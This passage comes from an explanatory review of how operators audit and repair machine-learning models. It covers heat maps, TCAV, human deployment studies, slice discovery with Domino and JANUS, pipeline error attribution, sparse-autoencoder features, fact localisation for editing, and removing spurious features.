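In an invented example, a network puts 200 untagged X-rays into age groups other than pre-puberty. If pasting the tag onto them changes 180 of the answers to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90, and if it changes 12, the score is 0.06. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as flawed if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. These cutoffs leave out networks whose answers a tag changes half the time, and such networks may be common in practice.

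### Heat maps with and without a suspicion

For images, a feature attribution is a heat map of the pixels that mattered to the model's output. Adebayo and colleagues tested four ways of making one. A gradient map shows which pixels the output is most sensitive to. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network.

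They compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Each of their three measures corresponds to a situation the engineer might be in:

- **Known-signal detection.** She suspects the tag, so she picks a tagged X-ray and makes a map for the flawed network. The measure compares this map with an ideal one that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
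- **Cause for concern.** She suspects nothing and looks only at untagged X-rays. The measure compares the flawed network's maps with a sound network's maps of the same images. A high value is bad, because nothing would alert her.
- **False alarm.** She gives a tagged X-ray to a sound network. The measure compares its map with the flawed network's map. A high value is bad, because she might reject a sound network.

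The table shows the results for hand X-rays. The first figure in each cell is the range for gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and the second is for Guided Backprop.

| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.19–0.21; 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.24–0.29; 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 | 0.47–0.49; 0.51 |

An engineer who already suspects the tag can therefore find it with any of the four methods. None of them marks the blur reliably, even when she knows to look for it. A blurred background has no object to highlight and is recognizable by its missing detail.

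Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps would not alert someone who looked only at untagged images. They are probably right, but their figures are weaker evidence for this than the paper suggests. On their own scale, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so most of the flawed network's maps looked different from the sound network's. The engineer couldn't see this difference because she has no second network to compare with. Two sound networks trained from different random starts might also differ by this much.

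### Sound models that look guilty

The false alarms are the most worrying result for an auditor. The team also compared the sound network's maps of tagged images with the ideal map, which marks only the tag. On dog photos, the sound network's gradient maps matched this ideal slightly better (0.76) than the flawed network's (0.71), so seeing the tag highlighted on such a map would not have helped someone tell which network produced it.

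Some of these apparent false alarms may reflect small but real effects. The spurious score counts only changed answers, so a sound network's probabilities could still shift a little when the tag appears. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a speech emotion classifier was trained on recordings with planted coughs. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average AUC of 0.92. But they also gave the cough some weight for a classifier trained on the original recordings, probably because its training data contained few coughs and they did affect its scores. An explanation can therefore be accurate about a small influence and still mislead a reader who takes any highlighted cough as proof of a flaw.

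False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. Suppose, in another invented example, that an operator checks 100 networks, 10 of which rely on a tag. If the maps highlight the tag in 9 of those 10 and in 45 of the 90 sound networks, the operator would get 54 alarms, and only one in six would be right.

### Testing for a concept by name

TCAV avoids some of these problems by testing the whole class for a concept that the user chooses. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start with example images of the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. They record the network's activations for both sets at one layer and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The direction that separates the sets, a vector v, represents the concept inside the network.

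For an image x, with activations f(x) and a score h for the class, the sensitivity to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

If S(x) is positive, a small step towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this holds. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 45 of 50 zebra photos, the TCAV score is 0.9. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so a tiny positive effect on every photo would give a score of 1.

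Any set of images, even a meaningless one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

They also tested whether people can get the same information from heat maps. They trained networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, and used accuracy on photos without captions to estimate whether a network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heat maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. TCAV scores closely matched the estimates of what the networks relied on. However,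 the workers did not read TCAV scores, so the experiment compares people's readings of heat maps with raw TCAV scores.

In the 2022 tests, Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for them, but struggled to detect the blur even when they tested for it. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than heat maps. When they tested only the concepts that a radiologist would check, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores were too similar to distinguish flawed networks, including those that relied on the tag, from sound ones.

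Ranking training examples with influence functions had the same limitation, and one common check was also misleading. It measures what share of the most influential training images belong to the same class as the image being explained, and a higher share is supposed to be a good sign. The flaw raised this share, so an auditor who trusted the check would have preferred the flawed network.

### Would people deploy the flawed model?

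Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one kind of explanation, and only some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

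| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3, and the differences from the group without explanations were statistically significant. Adebayo and colleagues still treat this as a failure because a 3 is the middle of the scale and doesn't reject the model. The rating fell to 2 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV scores.

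That verdict is a little harsh on SmoothGrad and TCAV. With either method, people who had no warning rated the sound model one point above the flawed one, while people without explanations rated them equally. This difference would be useful to a company that sent every model rated 3 for further checks. Influence functions produced no such difference, because they lowered the sound model's rating as well.

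However, the result is a failure as an audit. An operator has to identify the tag to look for it in the raw data or remove it, and can't do that from a vague doubt. The one-point differences are also unreliable. People who had a warning but no explanation rated the flawed model higher than the sound one, and chance is the only good reason for that.

The warning also made people who saw no explanation more suspicious of the wrong model. It lowered their rating of the sound model from 4 to 3 and left their rating of the flawed model at 4.

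### Seeing something odd and overlooking it

An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photos, predictions and heat maps made with gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated each model on the same kind of scale. For the three methods in that order, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background.

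These ratings are lower than those the flawed model received in 2022, perhaps because a background fills much more of the picture than a tag does. With every method, a majority of testers said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. They had noticed the right problem, but some of them still recommended the model.

The testers rejected other faulty models more firmly, including one trained on wrong labels and one whose top layer the team reset to random values. They cited the wrong breed predictions and seldom mentioned the maps. Relying on the predictions was sensible, since the maps were little help with those faults. When the team trained one network with a photo's correct label and another with a wrong label, the two maps of that photo had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. Some methods, including variants of the layer-wise relevance propagation used in SpRAy,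 produced nearly the same map after the team reset the network's upper layers as before.

Most people can tell a beagle from a pug, but Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that testers might rely more on explanations when they can't judge the answers themselves. Many operators of medical models are in that position, so a convincing map could do them more harm.

People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can read the whole model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and some also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom.

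This rule overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, because the two extra bathrooms add $700,000. People who could see the formula were worse at noticing the error than people who saw only the model's answer, and they stayed closer to the inflated prediction. They were, however, better at predicting what a simple two-feature model would say.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In a later experiment, some participants saw a message in red saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The disadvantage of seeing the formula also disappeared in an experiment where people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model's.

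The formula was useful to the researchers, who searched it for weaknesses, saw the weight on bathrooms, and designed the unusual apartment to exploit it. The participants had a different task, which was to price twelve apartments. This is good evidence for separating audits from everyday use, since someone busy with a case is unlikely to question the model behind it.

### Professionals and language models

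Experience with the task does not necessarily help. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Participants decided whether each case was risky after seeing a model's risk score, either alone or with a bar chart of each feature's contribution and a short written list of reasons. The study tested eight versions of Shapley values, the kind of attribution that SHAP produces. No version made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made people more confident in their decisions.

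The analysts judged individual cases rather than looking for a hidden flaw in the model, so the study doesn't measure how well they would audit it. Even so, gaining confidence without accuracy is a bad sign in a reviewer who has to stay sceptical. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that standard computed scores for explanations, such as faithfulness and sparsity, did not predict which ones people would find clear, so an operator can't rely on those scores alone to choose an explanation for readers.

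A doctor's knowledge can make an explanation more useful when the error is already known. Kim and colleagues consulted a doctor about a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. TCAV showed that the model's grade 1 predictions were sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight. This explanation of the error is plausible, but it comes from one doctor who already knew which mistake to explain and which signs to test.

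Explanations written by language models are even easier to believe. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds. Participants rated reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, as the least helpful, with 56.5% positive ratings. They preferred explanations generated separately to support the answer, although these played no part in producing it. The more convincing participants found the explanations, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers. When an explanation seemed unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, and most of those answers were wrong.

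Other studies disagree about whether bad explanations reduce trust. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites some in which incorrect explanations raised trust and others in which nonsensical ones lowered it. It notes that trust differs from understanding, and that many of these studies used tasks in which people could see the errors themselves. Some people may also barely look at explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) began as a study of trust but ended up examining what makes people engage with explanations at all.

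### Why snow was easier to find

These results look much worse than those of the husky experiment, in which nearly all the students named snow after seeing LIME's explanations. Those students had an easier task, because snow covers a large area and has an everyday name, and the classifier's two mistakes had already made many of them suspect it. In the 2022 study, by contrast, people who saw only the predictions gave the flawed classifier a 4, so its answers evidently looked fine.

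The questions also differed. Ribeiro and colleagues asked students how they thought the classifier told the animals apart, which encouraged them to look for a feature. Adebayo and colleagues asked testers for a recommendation and a reason. A student could succeed by naming snow as one possibility, while a tester had to consider the flaw serious enough to lower a rating.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) returns to the task of classifying huskies and wolves with better controls, including one for the possibility that any explanation makes people pay more attention. It measures whether people can predict the classifier's answers, which is harder to fake than a loss of trust. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting those answers than no explanation.

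The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People can recognise a visible flaw when the examples show it and they are told to look for a reason. They are much less likely to find a small or shapeless flaw while deciding whether a model is good enough.

### Choosing better cases

One reply is that auditors should look at better examples. This would help with the tag, because a heat map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image. If a fifth of the images have the tag, ten random images have about an 89% chance of including at least one with it. If only 1% have it, the chance is about 10%. SP-LIME might improve those odds if the tag counts as a feature and matters in enough decisions.

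The red message in the apartment experiment also shows that pointing out the right case works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual inputs automatically. This suits the apartment with three bathrooms but not the hospital tag, which is normal in the training data, so an outlier detector trained on that data is unlikely to flag it. The unusual and informative case is a tagged X-ray from another age group, which an operator may have to create or collect from a different hospital.

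Another option is to use a more faithful explanation method. He and colleagues report that methods chosen using their tests are better at detecting spurious correlations during debugging. However, faithfulness does not solve the problem of the missing tag, because even a perfectly faithful map of an untagged X-ray would show no tag.

### Working from a list of suspects

Operators could also keep a list of common flaws, such as hospital tags, image borders, scanner settings and missing values, and test for each. The fall to 2 among people who had both a warning and TCAV supports this. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise choosing inputs that contain the suspected signal and explaining the class that the signal is supposed to indicate.

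An operator who suspects a specific signal can often test for it more simply than by using an explanation. They can add the tag to images and count how many answers change, which gives the spurious score directly. The team used this test to confirm that their networks were flawed in the first place, and it worked for the blur, which the explanations mostly missed. Its result is a number rather than a picture that someone has to interpret, so it is also less likely to make people distrust every model. But it only works if the operator can add or remove the signal without changing anything else, which is easy for a tag and much harder for something like a patient's posture.

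A list can only contain flaws that someone has thought of. Few people would have listed the blue strips that SpRAy found around the aeroplanes.

### Letting software propose the suspects

An automated search could extend the list. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and uses the groups as concepts for TCAV. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step on their images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. They take this as a sign that ACE might miss hidden signals. They are surely right about the blur, which is not a separate part of the image that ACE could cut out. Their view seems too pessimistic for the tag, because if 1,000 images had it, 250 clean cut-outs of the same three letters could still form a group that anyone would notice.

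Newer methods search inside the network instead. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many internal features, most of which are inactive at any one time, so people can inspect them separately. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that these tools have shown promise with simple spurious features and can help uncover mislabelled examples and other dataset defects. However, they often fail on data unlike the training data, and spurious correlations remain very difficult to detect.

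An automated search can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as an operator can easily test its suggestions, for example by adding the suspected signal to images and counting how many answers change. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the model may be sound or the search may have missed a flaw, such as a reliance on blur.

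## Locating where a system fails

An operator who knows that a system makes mistakes can start from those mistakes instead of from a list of suspected features. The mistakes may occur mostly in one group of inputs, come from one stage of a system that combines several models, or depend on a feature inside a single model.

### Groups of inputs with many errors

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, and 60 of those errors fall in a group of 150 inputs. The model is right on 90 of those 150 inputs, or 60%, and on 810 of the other 850, or about 95%. An operator who saw only the overall accuracy of 90% wouldn't know that the errors were concentrated in one group.

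For data in tables, a program can search combinations of columns for groups on which a model often fails, such as patients over 80 with no recorded heart rate. Images seldom come with a label for the property that matters. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Some of these models rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and so make frequent errors on X-rays without one. Patients with a collapsed lung and no drain probably still need treatment.

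Their method, Domino, looks for such groups automatically. SpRAy groups a model's explanations, but Domino groups the inputs themselves and needs only labelled examples and the model's predictions. It first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, using a separate model trained on images and text. An image and a phrase that describes it have similar embeddings. Domino then sorts the images into groups by maximising

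Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) · P(z_i | j) · [P(y_i | j) · P(ŷ_i | j)]^γ

where z_i is the embedding of image i, y_i its true label, ŷ_i the model's prediction, and P(j) the share of images in group j. A larger γ makes the errors within a group more alike, while a smaller one makes the images more alike. To describe a group, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches what is left.

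Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with a known group on which the model did badly. The group was rare in the training data, had many wrong labels, or lacked a feature that usually went with the label. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On ordinary photos, the phrase Domino ranked first to describe the group was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of group.

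Domino therefore missed almost two-thirds of the groups, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that it could give operators a false sense of security. For misleading correlations in photos, sorting the examples by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's grouping. This makes sense because a model that relies on drains will mostly miss collapsed lungs on X-rays without them. Looking through the missed cases is an easy first step.

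*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) argues that Domino's descriptions may not match why the audited model failed, because they come from a separate model. It uses a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size", and then computes its answer from them. The method finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers and groups the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts. For each group, the paper measures what share of the ten most typical examples belong to the best-matching known group. Across four datasets, the average share ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 for CB-SLICE and from 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same jointly trained models.

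This comparison favours CB-SLICE, because its concept labels included the properties that defined several of the known groups, such as the background behind a bird. Labelling the right property is already much of the work of finding a group on which a model fails. CB-SLICE's discovery of an error that the researchers had not planted is more impressive. A model that added two handwritten digits often misread the second 3 in 3 + 3 as a 2, and so answered 5 instead of 6.

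Other recent methods change how the search proposes or confirms a group. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER compares the average embeddings of correctly and wrongly classified images and retrieves sentences that point to the cause of the errors. *GH-ESD* (2025) checks whether errors increase steadily as inputs better fit a proposed description, instead of drawing a sharp boundary around the group. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person check whether selected examples belong to a group, and tests this on models that detect toxic text.

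### Chance findings and fresh samples

A search across many groups will find some with high error rates by chance. If a model makes errors at random on 10% of inputs, a group of 20 has about a 1% chance of containing six or more errors, which is three times the expected number. An operator who searches 200 such groups will find about two with that many errors. In the group of 150 inputs, however, chance alone would produce about 15 errors and very rarely more than 25.

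To check whether a group is a chance finding, the operator writes down its description and then collects new inputs that fit it. In the invented example, 100 new inputs would produce about 40 errors if the group is real and about 10 if it is a chance finding. The operator can't reuse the original errors for this check, because they are the reason the group stood out.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) turns this into a procedure called JANUS. It starts with a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, it takes the error rate on examples with the property and subtracts the error rate on examples without it. In the invented case, this gap is about 35 points (40% − 5%).

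JANUS also creates decoys by shuffling the yes/no values of a property among the examples. A decoy has the same group size as the real property but no connection with the errors, so its gap shows what chance can produce. With L properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a threshold τ is

(L / K) · D(τ) / R(τ)

where R(τ) is the number of real properties with a gap of at least τ in either direction, and D(τ) is the number of decoys with such a gap. If 6 of 10 properties and 4 of 200 decoys pass, the estimate is (10/200) · 4/6, or about 3%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. It reports a property only if the gap in the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

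The researchers tested JANUS on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, using 160 questions that required finding a code in linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when getting from the project to the code took three lookups, and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern, four narrower versions of it and one unrelated pattern. In a separate analysis of a public benchmark of long documents, one property's gap fell from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set. Without a holdout set, an operator might have spent weeks working on that property.

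The fresh sample seems to matter more than the decoys. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors on that benchmark so that there was nothing to find, the holdout check reduced JANUS's false alarms from 23.0% of runs to 8.5%. The same check reduced false alarms from 4.6% to 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses.

Small audits also miss groups on which the model does fail more often. With the 115 to 160 examples used in these experiments, JANUS confirmed a simulated gap of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be about 36 points or more for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of simulations. An audit of this size that finds no gap is therefore weak evidence that the model fails equally often across groups.

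### Stages of a pipeline

Many systems pass an input through several models in turn, and any of them may cause a bad final answer. One way to locate the fault is to replace one model's output with a corrected version, run the remaining models as usual, and measure how much the final answers improve.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines where a system that writes captions for photos fails. The system's first stage, a detector, lists words for the objects and activities in the photo. A language model turns the words into 500 likely captions without access to the photo, and a reranker picks the caption that fits the photo best. Online workers corrected the output of each stage for 1,000 photos and judged the final captions.

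| Stage with corrected output | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker, so the experiment could have saved them from working on the wrong stage. Correcting all the stages and judging the results cost $1,850, probably much less than building a better detector to see whether it helps.

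However, the gains depend on which corrections people can make. Workers could delete bad captions from the language model's output but could not write better ones. The system would gain 1.5 points from that repair, but a language model that wrote better captions might help much more. Workers correcting the reranker had to choose from its top ten captions, and only 80.8% of photos had a satisfactory one among them.

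It is also hard to identify which stage caused an error when stages interact. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photo. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had used the word in an unlikely sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. A better output from any of the three might have prevented the mistake.

Correcting one stage can make the final answer worse. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced captions about a person instead. Across all the photos, correcting only the detector's activity words lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%.

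If two stages fail on the same 20 inputs, and the final answer is right only when both stages are right, correcting either stage alone fixes nothing, but correcting both fixes all 20. Testing the stages one at a time would therefore make each seem harmless, so Nushi and colleagues recommend testing combinations of corrections. The number of combinations grows quickly, from seven for three stages to 1,023 for ten. The method also requires stages whose outputs people can read and correct, which rules out the layers of a neural network.

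### Features inside a model

A single neuron in a language model is often active in unrelated contexts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these uses by converting the activations *x* at one layer into a much longer list of features *f(x)*, from which it then reconstructs *x*. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i(x)|

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first part penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second keeps most of the features at zero. A person can then read the texts that activate a feature most and give it a name, such as "negative film review".

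A feature that is active whenever the model makes a mistake may not contribute to it. The operator can test this by ablation, which means setting the feature to zero, running the rest of the model and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose switching off a feature corrects 120 of 200 wrong answers and changes few right ones, while switching off other, equally active features corrects about 10. This would be good evidence that the feature contributes to the errors. The fair baseline is the model run on the autoencoder's reconstruction rather than the original activations, because an imperfect reconstruction can change answers by itself. Like correcting one stage, ablation can miss a real cause, because a second feature may carry the same information and keep the answer wrong.

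There are often too many features to ablate one by one, and ranking them by how well they predict an outcome produces chance findings, as searching groups does. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features. The copies have roughly the same correlations as the originals but contain no additional information about the label. A logistic regression then predicts the label from the real features and the copies together. The score of feature j is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight:

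W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

A useless feature should lose to its copy about as often as it wins. The number of features with scores of −t or lower therefore estimates how many useless ones score at least t. The method selects every feature with a score of at least t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar applied this method to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in one layer. With q = 0.1, which aims for no more than 10% false discoveries on average, the method selected 129 of the 512, or about 25%. The formula implies that at most 11 features lost to their copies by 0.158 (the threshold margin) or more.

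The average score of the selected features was 5.40 times the average size of the rejected features' scores. This gap is partly expected, because the method selected features for their high scores. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can carry real information and still not outscore its copy, for example because a similar feature gets most of the weight. The guarantee requires copies that match the features' true distribution, but he drew them from a bell curve, and sparse features are mostly zero.

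The main limitation for locating errors is that the labels were the reviews' sentiment, not the model's own answers. The result concerns what information the features contain and doesn't show whether the model uses it. An operator could instead label each review by whether the model answered it wrongly, then ablate the features the method selects.

### Claims that can fail a test

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that a claim about an internal feature is useful for debugging only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some result could prove it wrong. The claim "This feature is related to drains" could survive almost any experiment. A more useful claim is that switching the feature off will correct most of the missed collapsed lungs and leave other diagnoses alone, because an experiment could easily disprove it.

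The paper criticises current claims of this kind on three grounds. Many features are not specific, so changing one affects several behaviours. They are often inconsistent, so the same change works on one input but not on a similar one. They are also underdetermined, meaning that several features seem to control the same behaviour and nothing shows which is the real cause. In one case the paper cites, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but it did not generalise to ordinary web text.

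Two explanations of what a neuron represents can fit the same data. For example, if every doctor in a translation model's training data is male, and every man is a doctor, a neuron that leads the model to choose masculine words could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only new examples, such as a female doctor or a male nurse, can show which it represents. If it represents "doctor", the model is biased by profession.

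The paper does include some successes. Experts improved a concept bottleneck model's assessment of knee arthritis by correcting its predicted concepts, and the Sieve system improved a model's code by adjusting features related to regular expressions (patterns for matching text). Both had a clear target and a measurable result. But according to the paper, none of the four families of methods it compares, including sparse autoencoders and concept bottlenecks, is at once falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

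Inconsistency seems to be a more serious problem for an operator than a feature that affects several behaviours. Such a feature can still help locate an error, although permanently removing it would damage other behaviours. When a finding is inconsistent, the operator can't tell which errors it explains.

### Finding a fact and changing it

It seems obvious that someone who wants to change what a model has learned should first find where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this using causal tracing. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure what share of the lost probability returns:

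(p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If restoring some layers raises the probability to 0.46, recovering about half of it, the researchers infer that those layers contain much of the information.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

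Part of the reason tracing didn't predict edit success may be that ROME edits almost always worked. Their average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict. But the high success rate also means that an edit can succeed far from where tracing places the fact. When Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, tracing results did correlate with edit success, though the choice of layer still mattered much more.

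In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with truthfulness. They studied a model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Sixteen heads seemed to represent truthfulness, and a simple change to them made answers more truthful than the same kind of change to random heads. But when they searched for the best possible change at each location, 16 random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, 5 worked about as well as retraining across the whole model. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the operator has found the cause.

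Tracing may also locate the same fact in different layers when the wording changes. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three ways of saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris were traced to layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few examples, but this variation is a problem for anyone who wants to edit a single layer.

Locating a fact within a model sometimes helps in editing it. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) searches for individual neurons instead of whole layers, and reports better edits than other methods that locate a fact before changing it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing, gradients and ablation agreed on where these models recalled facts. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in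 another, Dream. An operator can't know in advance which case applies, so the sensible test is to compare the best edit they can make at the suspected location with equally careful edits elsewhere.

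## Repairing a model that relies on the wrong features

Once an operator knows which feature a model should not use, they can change the inputs, the training examples, the training objective or the trained model itself. Any of these repairs can fail if the model stops using the feature but relies on something correlated with it instead.

### Deleting a column or editing its term

The simplest repair is to delete a column or word and retrain the model. The newsgroup classifier became more accurate on new web pages after online workers removed misleading words. Deleting a column works badly when another column contains much of the same information.

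Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom have asthma (all numbers are invented). The asthmatic patients get intensive care, so 5% of them die, compared with 10% of the others. Of the asthmatic patients, 900 use an inhaler, as do 100 of the others, and inhaler use has no effect on the death rate in either group. A model trained on both asthma and inhaler use therefore predicts a 5% risk of death for anyone with asthma and 10% for everyone else.

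The operator then deletes the asthma column and retrains the model. Among the 1,000 inhaler users, 45 + 10 = 55 died, and among the other 9,000 patients, 5 + 890 = 895 died. The new model therefore predicts a 5.5% risk of death for inhaler users and 9.9% for everyone else.

| Patients | Both columns | Asthma column deleted before retraining | Asthma term deleted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
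| Asthma and inhaler (900) | 5% | 5.5% | 9.3% |
| Asthma only (100) | 5% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| Inhaler only (100) | 10% | 5.5% | 9.3% |
| Neither (8,900) | 10% | 9.9% | 9.3% |

Retraining has hardly changed the dangerously low prediction for most asthmatic patients. It has also created a new error for the 100 inhaler users without asthma, whose predicted risk is now 5.5% instead of 10%.

The last column of the table follows Caruana's advice to delete a suspect term only after training. While the asthma column is available during training, using the inhaler feature doesn't improve the model's predictions. The asthma term averages zero over all patients, so deleting it gives everyone the average log odds, which correspond to a risk of 9.3%.

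That figure is probably still too low for an asthmatic patient who gets ordinary care, but nobody can estimate the right one from the records, because they contain almost no such patients. A doctor could use knowledge from other sources to raise the asthma curve above zero. If the model has split the effect between the asthma and inhaler curves, the operator has to edit both.

Editing can also correct the shape of a curve. Caruana uses an algorithm called pool adjacent violators to stop the predicted risk from falling after age 100. Suppose the age curve is 0.50 at 99, 0.60 at 100 and 0.40 at 101, with the same number of patients at each age. The curve falls between 100 and 101, so the algorithm replaces both of those values with their average, 0.50. An operator should only do this when they are confident that the real risk can't fall.

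*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows how substitution arises in a linear model. In one case, a genuine feature and two spurious ones all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. Many combinations of weights fit, but training often settles on the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gives each feature a weight of 2/3. If the operator deletes one spurious feature, the other two each get a weight of 1, so the model relies 50% more on the remaining spurious feature.

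They found a similar effect in a network that predicted whether celebrities in photos were wearing lipstick. The network received each photo along with separate inputs for two spurious features, hair colour and earrings. Without the hair colour input, its accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3% on people who wore earrings but no lipstick, the group most harmed when the network relies on earrings.

### Changing the training examples

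An operator can also change the examples so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, do this for photos with a method called SPIRE. In their main example, a network trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos, found 86.6% of the tennis rackets that appeared with people but only 41.2% of those that appeared without people.

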